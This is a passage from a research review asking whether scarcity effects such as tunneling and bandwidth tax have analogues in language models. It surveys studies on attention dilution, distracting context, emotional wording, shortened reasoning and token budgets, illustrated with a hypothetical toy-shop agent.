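In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) tested whether dilution makes a model lose track of its prompt. Xiang ran small models on pairs of different prompts, followed each pair with the same Wikipedia passage, and measured how quickly the difference inside the model faded. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, the difference shrank by about 36% each time the passage doubled in length. When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to compensate for the growing context, the difference shrank by only about 16%. It still shrank by 31% when an equally long stretch of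 the Wikipedia passage got the same boost instead, so most of the benefit came from attention to the prompt.

The same intervention changed behavior. Xiang told a small Qwen model to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The model stayed in French throughout in 31% of samples without a boost, and in 94% when Xiang used a milder boost to raise the instruction's attention scores. In a larger Qwen model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the context, which suggests that the instruction simply needed more attention.

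An agent could therefore overlook a rule without being under any pressure. In the toy shop, the requirement to forward safety reports is at the top of the context, and a month of ordinary emails dilutes the attention it gets. The shutdown warning is also at the top, and the emails dilute attention to it just as much. Under scarcity theory, the warning would draw attention away from the rule, so a general drop in attention to the system prompt is not evidence of tunneling.

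The agent's own writing could upset this balance. Xiang found that the language of a prompt often remained recognizable in freely generated text long after finer details had disappeared, apparently because each new sentence continued the language of the last. If the toy shop agent keeps writing notes about its sales target, it puts new tokens about sales just before its next action, while the safety rule falls farther back in the context. This may be the closest thing a model has to a preoccupation. It would be visible in the text, and deleting the notes would remove it.

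In a larger model, Llama-3-8B, extra attention to instructions helped the model follow a wide range of them. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added a constant to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer. Across 15 tasks, this worked at least as well as the alternatives they tried, including giving the instruction without a boost. Their theory treats instructions and other text as competing, and predicts that too large a boost will suppress details the model needs from the rest of the prompt. They report this kind of loss of relevance with a rival method that forces a minimum share of attention onto the instruction.

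These results show both halves of tunneling, a gain on the favored text and neglect of the rest, but researchers caused them by adding a number to the attention scores. To test whether urgent text has the same effect on its own, a researcher could subtract a constant from the attention scores of the shutdown warning, leaving its words in place, and see whether the lease check improves. Repeating this with a calm paragraph of the same length would show whether any improvement was due to urgency.

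Such a test should measure which words lose weight as well as how much weight the warning takes. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) studied models that receive several kinds of input and an instruction about which kind to use. Cutting attention to the words that named the kind of input made the models much worse at following the instruction, but cutting attention to words about the answer's format, or to a general system prompt, made almost no difference. A warning could therefore take a lot of weight from formatting words or a general prompt with little effect, but ruin the answer by taking a little from the one date that matters.

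### Words that draw a response whether or not they are relevant

Attentional capture is involuntary in people, and ordinary words can have a similar effect on language models. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put short distracting texts before simple questions. When the word "Promotion" came before a question about the color of a mango, the model became more likely to answer "Promotion." Across several Llama models and GPT-2 XL, words that appeared in the context typically became 10 to 100 times more likely as answers, though their starting probabilities were at most about 1 in 1,000. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment, and they say the name implies no resemblance to human cognition.

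They also traced the effect to particular heads. In questions about capital cities, a distracting fact raised the city it mentioned from an average rank of 1,757 among the model's possible next tokens to 38. When the researchers switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads, the city's average rank was 1,290 even with the distracting fact present. The model's other abilities suffered little. Showing capture requires causal evidence of this kind.

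Contextual entrainment does not amount to capture by urgency, though. It occurs even with random words, so a shutdown warning and a paragraph about the shop's history would both trigger it. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so content can matter, but Niu and colleagues did not compare urgent statements with calm ones. The correct capital also ranked first on average, with or without the distraction. A model that is more likely to mention the shutdown is not necessarily worse at reading a lease. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect extends to whole sentences and influences both factual answers and expressed opinions.

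A model can also keep attending to an earlier goal after it has stopped being relevant. *DeRail* (2026) examined a program that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. When the researchers changed the target at the start of a task, the program's attention shifted to different parts of the image. When they made the same change 24 steps in, attention shifted 46.1% less in one camera view and 54.6% less in the other, and much of it stayed around the gripper and the old target. This resembles tunneling on a task already under way, but the old target was not urgent, and the images were also different because the robot had moved by step 24. The measurement also does not show that the lingering attention caused the robot to fail to follow its new instruction.

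### The bounded-bandwidth model

A model might have a limited capacity that attention weights do not capture. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models of any size can accurately pass only a small amount of information from earlier tokens to later ones, and calls this amount the effective bandwidth. The term resembles "bandwidth tax" but refers to communication between parts of the input and is unrelated to worry.

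The formal model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), splits the input into an earlier and a later part. The answer must be computed from the later part and two limited kinds of information from the earlier part. The first is a summary of *a* bits, prepared without any knowledge of the later part, because tokens in these models cannot attend to the tokens after them. The second is a set of up to *b* individual tokens, which can be chosen based on the later part. Computing power is unlimited on both sides. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, wherever the input is split, and hard if *a* or *b* has to grow with the input.

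Looking up the item at a given position is easy, since it takes one token and no summary, but deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros is hard. If the list has 200 digits and the cut falls in the middle, the first half can contain anywhere from 0 to 100 ones. For any two of those counts, some second half would produce a majority of ones with one count and not with the other. The summary therefore has to distinguish 101 possibilities, which takes 7 bits. Longer lists need larger summaries, even if a few digits can be read directly.

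Other hard problems include determining whether a route connects two points in a network, and finding two earlier numbers that, when added to the last one, give a multiple of a given number. Finding a single earlier number that does this is easy. Some contradictions in a lease have a similar structure, because any two of the start date, the length of the term and the end date may look fine together even when all three are impossible.

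The predictions held up well in experiments with GPT-4o and with Claude and Gemini models of the time. Without written reasoning, the models mostly stayed accurate on the easy problems as inputs grew, but none did better than chance on the hard ones at a length of 200. With hotel reviews, the models were also much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

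Written reasoning helps because it divides a hard problem into easy steps. A model that writes down a running count needs only the last count and the next digit to continue. Schnabel and colleagues proved that, with enough reasoning, a 2-bit summary and 3 attended tokens per step are enough for any yes-or-no problem a computer can solve. In the proof, the model writes out every step of a simple computer's work, so the reasoning can become impractically long.

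Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that for three of the hard problems, the length of the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on these problems with reasoning on, but its accuracy fell to chance with reasoning off. Letting it reason in its answer instead, for up to 50 or 100 words, recovered only part of the lost accuracy on two of the problems. An agent that cut its reasoning short to save money could miss a contradiction in the lease for this reason alone.

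The limits in the BAPO model, *a* and *b*, are the same whether the text concerns a shutdown or the weather, so they don't by themselves imply that urgency causes a bandwidth tax. An ideal solver would use none of its *b* tokens on a warning that is irrelevant to the lease, and would have just as much capacity for the lease as before. A bandwidth tax requires the further assumption that real models attend to the warning anyway and have less capacity left for the lease as a result.

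That extra assumption is testable. If it is right, a threat should hurt performance on counting and matching problems more than an equally long calm paragraph does, but have little effect on simple lookups, and written reasoning should undo much of the damage. If the threat harmed lookups just as badly, limited bandwidth would be a poor explanation. Schnabel and colleagues do not know what causes the limit, so it is also unclear whether competition for attention weights is involved.

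### Capping the number of tokens a model can attend to

*Computational Economics in Large Language Models* (Reddy, Khan and colleagues, 2025) claims to show a language model responding to scarcity through its attention. It treats attention heads as economic agents that compete for a limited budget. The researchers took BERT-base, an older text-classification model with 110 million parameters, and limited how many tokens each head could attend to from any position. Each head kept the *k* highest-scoring tokens and gave the rest a weight of zero. They measured accuracy on a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

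| Tokens allowed (*k*) | Accuracy | Gini coefficient | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (no cap) | 84.5% | 0.58 | 4.31 |
| 128 | 83.2% | 0.67 | 3.85 |
| 64 | 81.5% | 0.75 | 3.42 |
| 32 | 78.9% | 0.82 | 2.99 |

When a few tokens receive most of the attention weight, entropy is lower and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is higher. Reddy and colleagues conclude from these figures that the model reacted to scarcity like a rational economic agent, by moving its attention to the most valuable tokens.

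The cap produces this pattern even if the model's attention scores stay the same. Setting the smallest weights to zero and sharing their total among the others always makes a distribution more concentrated, unless those weights were already zero. In the lease example with 120 neutral tokens, a cap of 32 raises the date's weight from 0.55 to 0.83. Scores in later layers can change because their input has changed, so this arithmetic might not explain all of the concentration in BERT. To find out, the researchers would have had to calculate the cap's effect on the original weights and compare the result with what they measured.

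They had planned a better test. They hypothesized that heads without a cap would become more selective as the budget shrank, which arithmetic alone would not guarantee. But the published figures average over all the heads, so they can't show whether this happened. The paper also describes a gentler form of scarcity that subtracts a constant penalty from the attention scores. In the paper's formula, the penalty is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the softmax fraction and leaves every weight unchanged.

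Accuracy does fall, but BERT can lose a good deal of its attention before its performance suffers much. However, the sentences it read were the same at every budget, and none mentioned a shortage. A test of scarcity theory would need to do the reverse, leaving the heads intact and changing only the text so that it describes something running out.

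## Does a crowded context lower performance on the task at hand?

Unneeded text in the context can make a language model worse at a task, which is the closest thing these models have to a bandwidth tax. The resemblance is partial because the human effect depends on what the shortage means to the person. In the mall experiment, raising the repair bill was enough to lower poorer shoppers' scores. A model can lose accuracy when its context fills up with essays or blank space, a loss that comes from crowding and involves no capture.

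### Failing with the facts in reach

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the facts and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between them. The problems included adding three numbers from a list of 50, grade-school math, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming tasks. Earlier research found that models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long context, so the researchers put the facts at the very beginning, where models find them easily.

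They also asked the models to copy out the facts and the question word for word. In a context of 30,000 tokens, mostly essays, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without the essays. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the math problems fell from 70.6% to 35.5% when 26,250 tokens of essays separated the facts from the question.

To remove the distraction, the researchers then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The facts stayed as far from the question as before, and accuracy still dropped on every task.

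| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: no filler / 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B: no filler / 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% / 47.0% | 66.0% / 32.0% |
| Math | 86.1% / 66.5% | 64.5% / 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% / 41.7% | 53.8% / 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% / 7.3% | 34.8% / 26.9% |

Distracting content cannot explain these losses, because the model could not read the filler. The copying test makes it unlikely that the models failed to find the facts, but does not rule it out, because a model might find the facts when asked to copy them in a separate request but miss them while solving the problem. The distance between the facts and the question does not fully explain the losses either. When the researchers put blank space before the facts, so that the facts and the question were next to each other, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

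Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the math problems, 1.0 on the exam questions and nothing on the addition problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the math problems.

### Length or similar text?

Masking may itself lower performance. It hides the filler but leaves each token's position number unchanged, so the model sees a gap of 30,000 positions between the facts and the question, which never happens in training. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by placing a four-digit code in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the rest of the context was neutral text, such as random words, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. The table above is therefore weak evidence about ordinary long documents.

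Length may still harm reasoning. On exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, and blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Liu did not test longer neutral text on these questions, but readable essays halved Mistral's math score in the earlier experiment. For small models, then, neutral text seems to lower accuracy only slightly on tasks that require finding information, and more on tasks that require reasoning.

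Liu attributes the drop in accuracy to competition between the target sentence and others in the context. When the context was filled with sentences in the same form as the target, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821," accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more. In shorter contexts, Liu could separate the effects of two kinds of sentence. Those that gave a different code for the same word caused nearly all the loss. With similar sentences about other words, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

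However, this is weak evidence of limited capacity, because nothing marked which code was right and even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Liu also found that the share of attention on the target sentence predicted the loss far better than length did, as the softmax formula would suggest. But attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation when the context held no rival code, and Liu did not change the attention to see whether performance recovered.

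In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) avoided the ambiguity by repeating the target question and telling the model to answer only that question. They kept the number of distracting problems the same but made the problems more similar to the target. Accuracy fell on math problems and especially on analogies, where each distractor suggested a different rule. It did not fall on a task where the names in the question showed which passage to use.

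The losses can be much larger in bigger models and more realistic tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of unneeded text to 11 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with someone else's chat history, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On a simulated retail customer service task that requires tool use, the same additions lowered its score from 74.8 to 70.4, 40.0 and 25.2, respectively.

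The damage from chat history shows that text can lower performance without resembling the task. A model may treat an old conversation as part of the current one. Tools raised scores when the context was clean, but when it contained distracting text, agents with tools did worse than the same models without them. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents trust whatever their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

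These results suggest that an old draft of the lease is a more obvious danger to the toy shop agent than the shutdown warning, because the agent could mistake the draft's dates for the real ones. The warning has almost nothing in common with a lease, so if it seriously lowered the agent's performance, similarity would be a poor explanation.

### Newer models

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Scores averaged over the whole range were 24.3% lower than scores averaged up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained excellent at learning from examples in its context, but its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7. These drops reflect more than crowding, because some tasks also become harder as they grow, and the testers cut the middle out of documents that exceeded a model's limit.

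*GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of facts hidden in long documents, found less decline in more recent models. GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44% as the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate decline. The kind of text surrounding the facts had no clear effect.

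Meaningless text can even improve performance. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that adding the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one task from 61.7% to 91.7%, apparently because the model could use the extra tokens for computation. A person would probably not do better on a test after reading a list of numbers, and we would not expect the model to improve if extra text imposed a general tax on its capacity.

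### Doing two things at once

A preoccupied person is doing something extra, even if it is only worrying. Gupta and colleagues tested something closer to this than studies of filler do, by giving five small models a second job alongside the main one. Remembering a sequence of three words lowered scores on analogies by 6.5 points but did not lower scores on math. Counting keywords lowered math scores by 6.1 points, and doing some arithmetic lowered them by 3.2. The two jobs therefore shared a limit, at least on some tasks. But the prompt required the second job, whereas a preoccupation would have to make the model do extra work that nobody had asked for.

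The same researchers trained a classifier to recognize this kind of load from a model's internal activations, then steered the activations toward the low-load pattern without changing the prompt. Scores on two sets of questions about long documents rose by an average of 0.42 points out of 100. If the high-load pattern does reflect a shortage of capacity, relieving the shortage this way improves performance very little.

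Models also follow instructions less reliably when the list is long. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or 18 when every word needed replacing. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) used the same method on seven models and found that all of them followed rules less well later in the list and later in the answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined sharply. The toy shop's prompt has only a few rules, so if a model fails to forward the magnet complaint, the number of instructions is probably not the cause.

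### Leftovers from earlier turns

An agent's context also fills up with earlier turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had a simulated user reveal complete instructions piece by piece. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six tasks. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

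Some of this loss comes from working with incomplete information, but another of their tests isolates the effect of leftover text. In that test, the user repeated every piece in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message with no conversation before them. It had all the information both times, so the 14-point gap must come from the earlier turns. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer too soon and then rely on their own wrong answers.

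The models' best attempts at each problem were only 16% worse than before, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled, which does not look much like reduced capacity. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also argues that models misread what users want rather than lack capacity, and it found that rewriting the users' messages recovered much of the loss. The rewording matters more in some systems that answer from retrieved documents, where *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that much of the loss appeared before any conversation began.

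Later models still do worse as a dialogue goes on. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The grader could not see the results of earlier tool calls, which may explain some of that decline.

### A concern that spreads

A concern in the context can also affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored memories about a user's private life and then a professional task. In one case, the user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalog. The agent might then set the validation tool to "quick" when the job called for "comprehensive." Other memories described a user who always bought the cheapest option, which could lead an agent to choose a cheaper service or allow fewer retries.

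The neutral memories matched the memories of thrift, impatience and similar traits in length, format and detail, so crowding alone could not explain a difference between them. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neutral memories shifted 5% to 12% of the critical settings to worse values, while the trait memories shifted 38% to 83%. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures show that such drift is possible but don't measure how common it is. The study covered how agents set up a tool but not which tool they chose.

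Some of the effect came from shared words, for example when a memory about economy flights was followed by a setting called "economy." When Dabas and colleagues moved memories to scenarios that shared no words with them, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the memories drew the model's attention away from the request and the tool description, and moved its activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be thrifty or hasty does. Steering the activations against that direction, with the memories still in the context, corrected 49 of 66 bad settings.

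But the mechanism this test supports is a misapplied preference. The agent acted as if the user had asked for thrift everywhere, which is different from being too preoccupied to choose well. A loss of capacity should produce errors of all kinds, but the researchers counted only shifts in the direction each memory suggested. The toy shop agent might therefore run a cursory check on the lease because its context is full of talk about saving money, even if it is capable of a thorough one.

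### Does urgency add to the cost?

*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) came closest to comparing urgent text with calm text. It rewrote 900 math and science problems in six emotional tones, keeping every quantity the same, and tested 18 models. Emotional wording typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points. Fearful versions lowered it by an average of 5.2 points, disgusted ones by 6.4 and joyful ones by 1.9. Neutral paraphrases of similar length made no consistent difference, and neither did bureaucratic or archaic wording.

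Part of this resembles capture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the errors of four small models and attributed 30.0% of the errors on emotional versions to language that drew the model away from the important numbers, compared with 13.8% for the neutral paraphrases. But the effect nearly disappears in stronger models. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the original grade-school math problems and 95.8% on the emotional versions, but it also scored 95.8% after the researchers removed the emotion.

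The emotion in these problems was also part of the task, since the model could not read the numbers without reading the complaints around them, whereas the bandwidth tax concerns a worry separate from the task. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, came closer to testing this by putting a short emotional sentence before an otherwise unchanged question. A fearful sentence lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on math problems from 95.0% to 94.7%, while paraphrasing the question itself to convey fear lowered it to 92.1%. On medical exam questions, making the added sentence more extreme had little further effect.

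A separate expression of fear therefore seems to do almost no harm. However, these sentences were only a few words long and carried no consequences for the model, and the comparison prompt had no neutral sentence in their place. Other studies of pressure measure behavior rather than ability. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), pressure wording made seven models discount delayed rewards 2.8 times as steeply. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), models wrote less when the task itself was urgent.

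No published study appears to have compared how an urgent passage and a neutral passage of equal length in a model's context affect its performance on an unrelated task. In the toy shop, any drop in performance on the lease check caused by a calm paragraph would be the effect of crowding, and only a further drop with an equally long shutdown warning would suggest capture. The evidence so far supports the claim that crowding lowers performance in some models, but a bandwidth tax from urgency remains untested.

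### Taking the text away

The drop in performance from a crowded context largely disappears when the extra text is removed. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from the copy alone in a new, much shorter prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised its math score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it had scored with no essays at all. The shop's software could similarly send the lease to the same model in a fresh context, whereas the father cannot clear his mind of the rent this way.

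This works only if a person or program can tell what the task needs. Dabas and colleagues tried a filter to remove irrelevant memories before the agent acted. It removed every harmful memory in their own scenarios, where private life and work were unrelated. On 50 harder cases, it discarded 39% of the memories the agent needed and kept about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

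## Do models reason less when the context is crowded or a budget is running out?

Several recent models also write less reasoning when irrelevant text comes before a problem. Models can solve some problems only if they write out their reasoning, so shortening it could lower performance on many tasks at once, as a bandwidth tax would. However, the reasoning gets shorter even when the irrelevant text isn't urgent, and telling a model that its budget is tight often has very little effect.

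### The same problem after Shakespeare

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same 400 olympiad math questions and 198 PhD-level science questions in four settings. Each question appeared alone, together with a second unrelated problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays that the prompt labeled "old data," or as the second turn of a conversation that had started with a different problem. The models had ample room to reason in every setting, with a limit of 80,000 tokens.

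The table gives the results for two of the models, with tokens averaged per problem.

| Setting | gpt-oss-120b, olympiad math: accuracy / reasoning tokens | Gemini 3 Flash, science: accuracy / reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 73.8% / 24,180 | 89.6% / 12,927 |
| Two problems at once | 64.0% / 17,408 | 89.4% / 7,918 |
| After Shakespeare | 64.0% / 11,876 | 89.6% / 10,922 |
| After an earlier turn | 69.3% / 19,831 | 88.7% / 3,334 |

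Gemini's traces were 74% shorter after an earlier turn, the largest cut in the study, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. On the math problems, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by 51% after Shakespeare and lost almost ten points of accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Thinking, the other three models, also wrote less in every setting, except that Kimi wrote slightly more on the math problems after an earlier turn.

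Shorter traces seem to reduce accuracy more on harder problems. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the math problems 50 times each, with and without the plays, and found that most of the accuracy loss was on the medium and hard ones. On easy problems, the missing reasoning was mostly unnecessary.

On a set of easier math problems, even a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages shortened it by about half. The subject of the text hardly mattered. With olympiad lemmas and their proofs in place of Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b wrote 11,055 tokens and scored 63.5%, almost the same as with Shakespeare.

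The traces contain no sign that the plays confused the models. In one trace, the model briefly considers whether a math problem comes from *Coriolanus*, dismisses the idea and goes back to the math.

### Fewer second looks

Most of the lost reasoning would have come after the model first stated a possible answer. Rodionov and colleagues located that point in each trace. With the problem alone, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 797 tokens up to that point and 2,624 after it. With Shakespeare in the context, it wrote 698 and 1,677, so about 90% of the reduction came after that point. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, the share was about 97%.

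After its first answer, a model can check its work, try another method or look for a case it missed. Qwen3-32B did this less often when the problem came after Shakespeare's plays. When it stated a final answer in its trace, it stopped there 68% of the time, compared with 57% when it was given the problem alone.

This might have happened because the earlier reasoning differed and left less to doubt. To test that, the researchers deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the context. The traces ended within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare, and 46% with 16,000. The word "Wait," which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the continuations without added text and in 5% with 16,000 tokens. The traces were identical across conditions up to the cut,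 so the added text must have caused the difference.

The same test gave a less clear result for Gemma. Of the traces that Gemma originally wrote after Shakespeare, 16.1% ended whether or not the plays were in the context. An earlier conversation doubled that share to 32.9%. Gemma still reasons less after Shakespeare, so the plays must reduce its reasoning at an earlier stage of the trace, or in a way this test does not detect.

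The added text also made Qwen3-32B more confident in the same work. The researchers interrupted its traces and had it rate how likely its partial solution was to be correct. For traces written with only the problem in context, it chose the highest rating 62.0% of the time with nothing added and 90.4% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added. The gap was smaller, 85.9% against 90.4%, when it gave a number instead of choosing a phrase such as "almost certain." Higher confidence could lead a model to check its answer less, but nobody altered the confidence to see whether the checking changed.

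Extra reasoning also seems to go into checking. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort settings often led coding agents to do more verification. An agent that reasons less may therefore reach its first answer in much the same way as usual but not check it.

### Making a model think longer

If short reasoning were the only cause of the lost accuracy, making the model reason longer should restore it. Rodionov and colleagues tried this in several ways, with mixed results.

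They took reasoning traces that the models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the context and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the context, and to 71.8% when they were removed before the model continued, close to the 72.7% it had scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B went from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, well short of the 74.5% it had scored on the problems alone. Both models also checked for longer without the plays. So irrelevant text makes a model less likely to check its work, and the checks it does make are less useful.

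Asking for more effort in the prompt did not close the gap in length. When the problem followed Shakespeare text, a prompt that called for the most thorough reasoning possible made gpt-oss-120b write 14% more, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. It still wrote only about half as much as it did with the same prompt and the problem alone. Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B gained a few points of accuracy from this prompt.

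Further training restored the length of the model's reasoning but not its accuracy. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on examples that often had Shakespeare or unrelated conversation before the problem, then tested it on the easier math problems with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

| Irrelevant text | Cut in reasoning: before / after training | Drop in accuracy: before / after training |
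|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 29% / 2% | 3.1 points / 2.3 points |
| Earlier conversation | 40% / 9% | 5.4 points / 6.3 points |

The trained model wrote nearly as much as it did on a bare problem but still lost about as much accuracy as before. So shorter reasoning cannot be the main reason irrelevant text lowers accuracy on these problems. This fits Du and colleagues' experiments, in which text the model could not attend to still lowered accuracy.

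Rodionov and colleagues suggest that models learn to check their work on standalone problems and that the habit does not carry over well to other kinds of input, but they do not explain what happens inside the model. The training result supports their suggestion, because about a day of extra training changed how much the model wrote, and a fixed limit on capacity would probably not have changed so easily.

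This matters for scarcity theory because Shakespeare's plays contain no threat to the model and no warning that something is running out. Suppose the toy shop agent spends half as many tokens on the lease at the end of a bad month. The shutdown warning may not be the cause, because a month of ordinary emails could have the same effect. Shorter reasoning alone could also make the agent miss a contradiction between two dates, since that is the sort of thing a second look catches.

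Shorter reasoning would be evidence of scarcity only if an urgent passage shortened it more than a calm passage of the same length. The evidence on urgency is indirect and mixed. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* found that models wrote less when the task itself was urgent, but in another experiment, agents under survival pressure did not write down shorter beliefs.

### Telling an agent its budget

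A token limit is a shortage that applies to the model's own reasoning, so it should be a favorable case for the analogy. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of how knowing about such a limit affects an agent. The agent repaired short faulty programs. It submitted a new version, learned how many hidden tests the program passed, and tried again, up to ten times.

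In the main experiment, the budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The researchers varied whether the prompt mentioned the budget and whether the software enforced it. They ran each of 136 tasks four times per condition, using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Budget enforced? | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
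| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the budget lowered the agent's success rate by 20 points, because it stopped many runs before they reached a solution. Telling the agent about the budget did not help. It changed the success rate by −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7) compared with giving the agent an unrelated sentence of the same length.

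The unrelated sentence, which said only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations, raised the success rate by 7.2 points over no sentence at all. Announcing the budget raised it by 4.4 points. Without the unrelated sentence for comparison, Nabi and colleagues might have concluded that the announcement made the agent manage its tokens better. They tried only one such sentence, so its mention of evaluations may have mattered. The result still illustrates how easily sensitivity to the prompt can be mistaken for a response to scarcity.

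The agent spent 1,053 tokens per repaired program when it was told its budget and 992 when it was shown the unrelated sentence. Scarcity theory predicts that a known limit improves focus, but the agent was, if anything, slightly less efficient. When the budget allowed only one attempt, announcing the limit lowered the success rate by 4.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 8.1). A countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than a neutral line in the same place.

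One variant came closer to a threat. It warned that exceeding the budget would end the attempt immediately. The agent repaired 54.3% of the programs in that variant, compared with 57.9% when the prompt stated only the budget. The variant had only 138 runs, so the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers treated it as exploratory. The agent also wrote at most 512 tokens per reply, so its reasoning had little room to shrink. Frontier models may use budget information better than this agent did.

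Other experiments also found that models follow stated limits loosely. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on average when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. The request had some effect, but the model drifted toward a length that depended on the problem, and accuracy stayed flat. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the effort setting barely changed how much two reasoning models wrote about arithmetic problems. It interprets the setting as mainly an upper limit, with training determining how much of that limit a model uses.

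Agents with larger budgets tend to use them. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents searching a source that kept returning nothing useful. Agents that knew they had eight actions answered at the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget, the agents answered at the sixteenth and were no more successful. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the prompt stated a budget of 5 million tokens, and many agents used it all before submitting their work. Some did substantially better when the researchers left the budget in the prompt but stopped enforcing it.

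These agents behave more as if they had not checked their remaining token budget than as if they were preoccupied with it. This is evidence that a plainly worded token limit does not capture their attention, though a threat of shutdown might.

### When thinking less makes sense

Even when a shortage does shorten an agent's reasoning, the agent may be doing the right thing. Another check is worth making as long as

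*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the check will correct a mistake, *v* is the value of correcting it, and *c* is the cost of the check, including whatever else the agent could have done with the tokens. Suppose a second look at the lease has a 1% chance of catching an error worth $200. The check is worth $2, so an agent that pays ten cents for it should go ahead. But if the agent has only fifteen cents left and needs ten of them to send its answer, it should skip the check, because without the answer the whole job is worthless.

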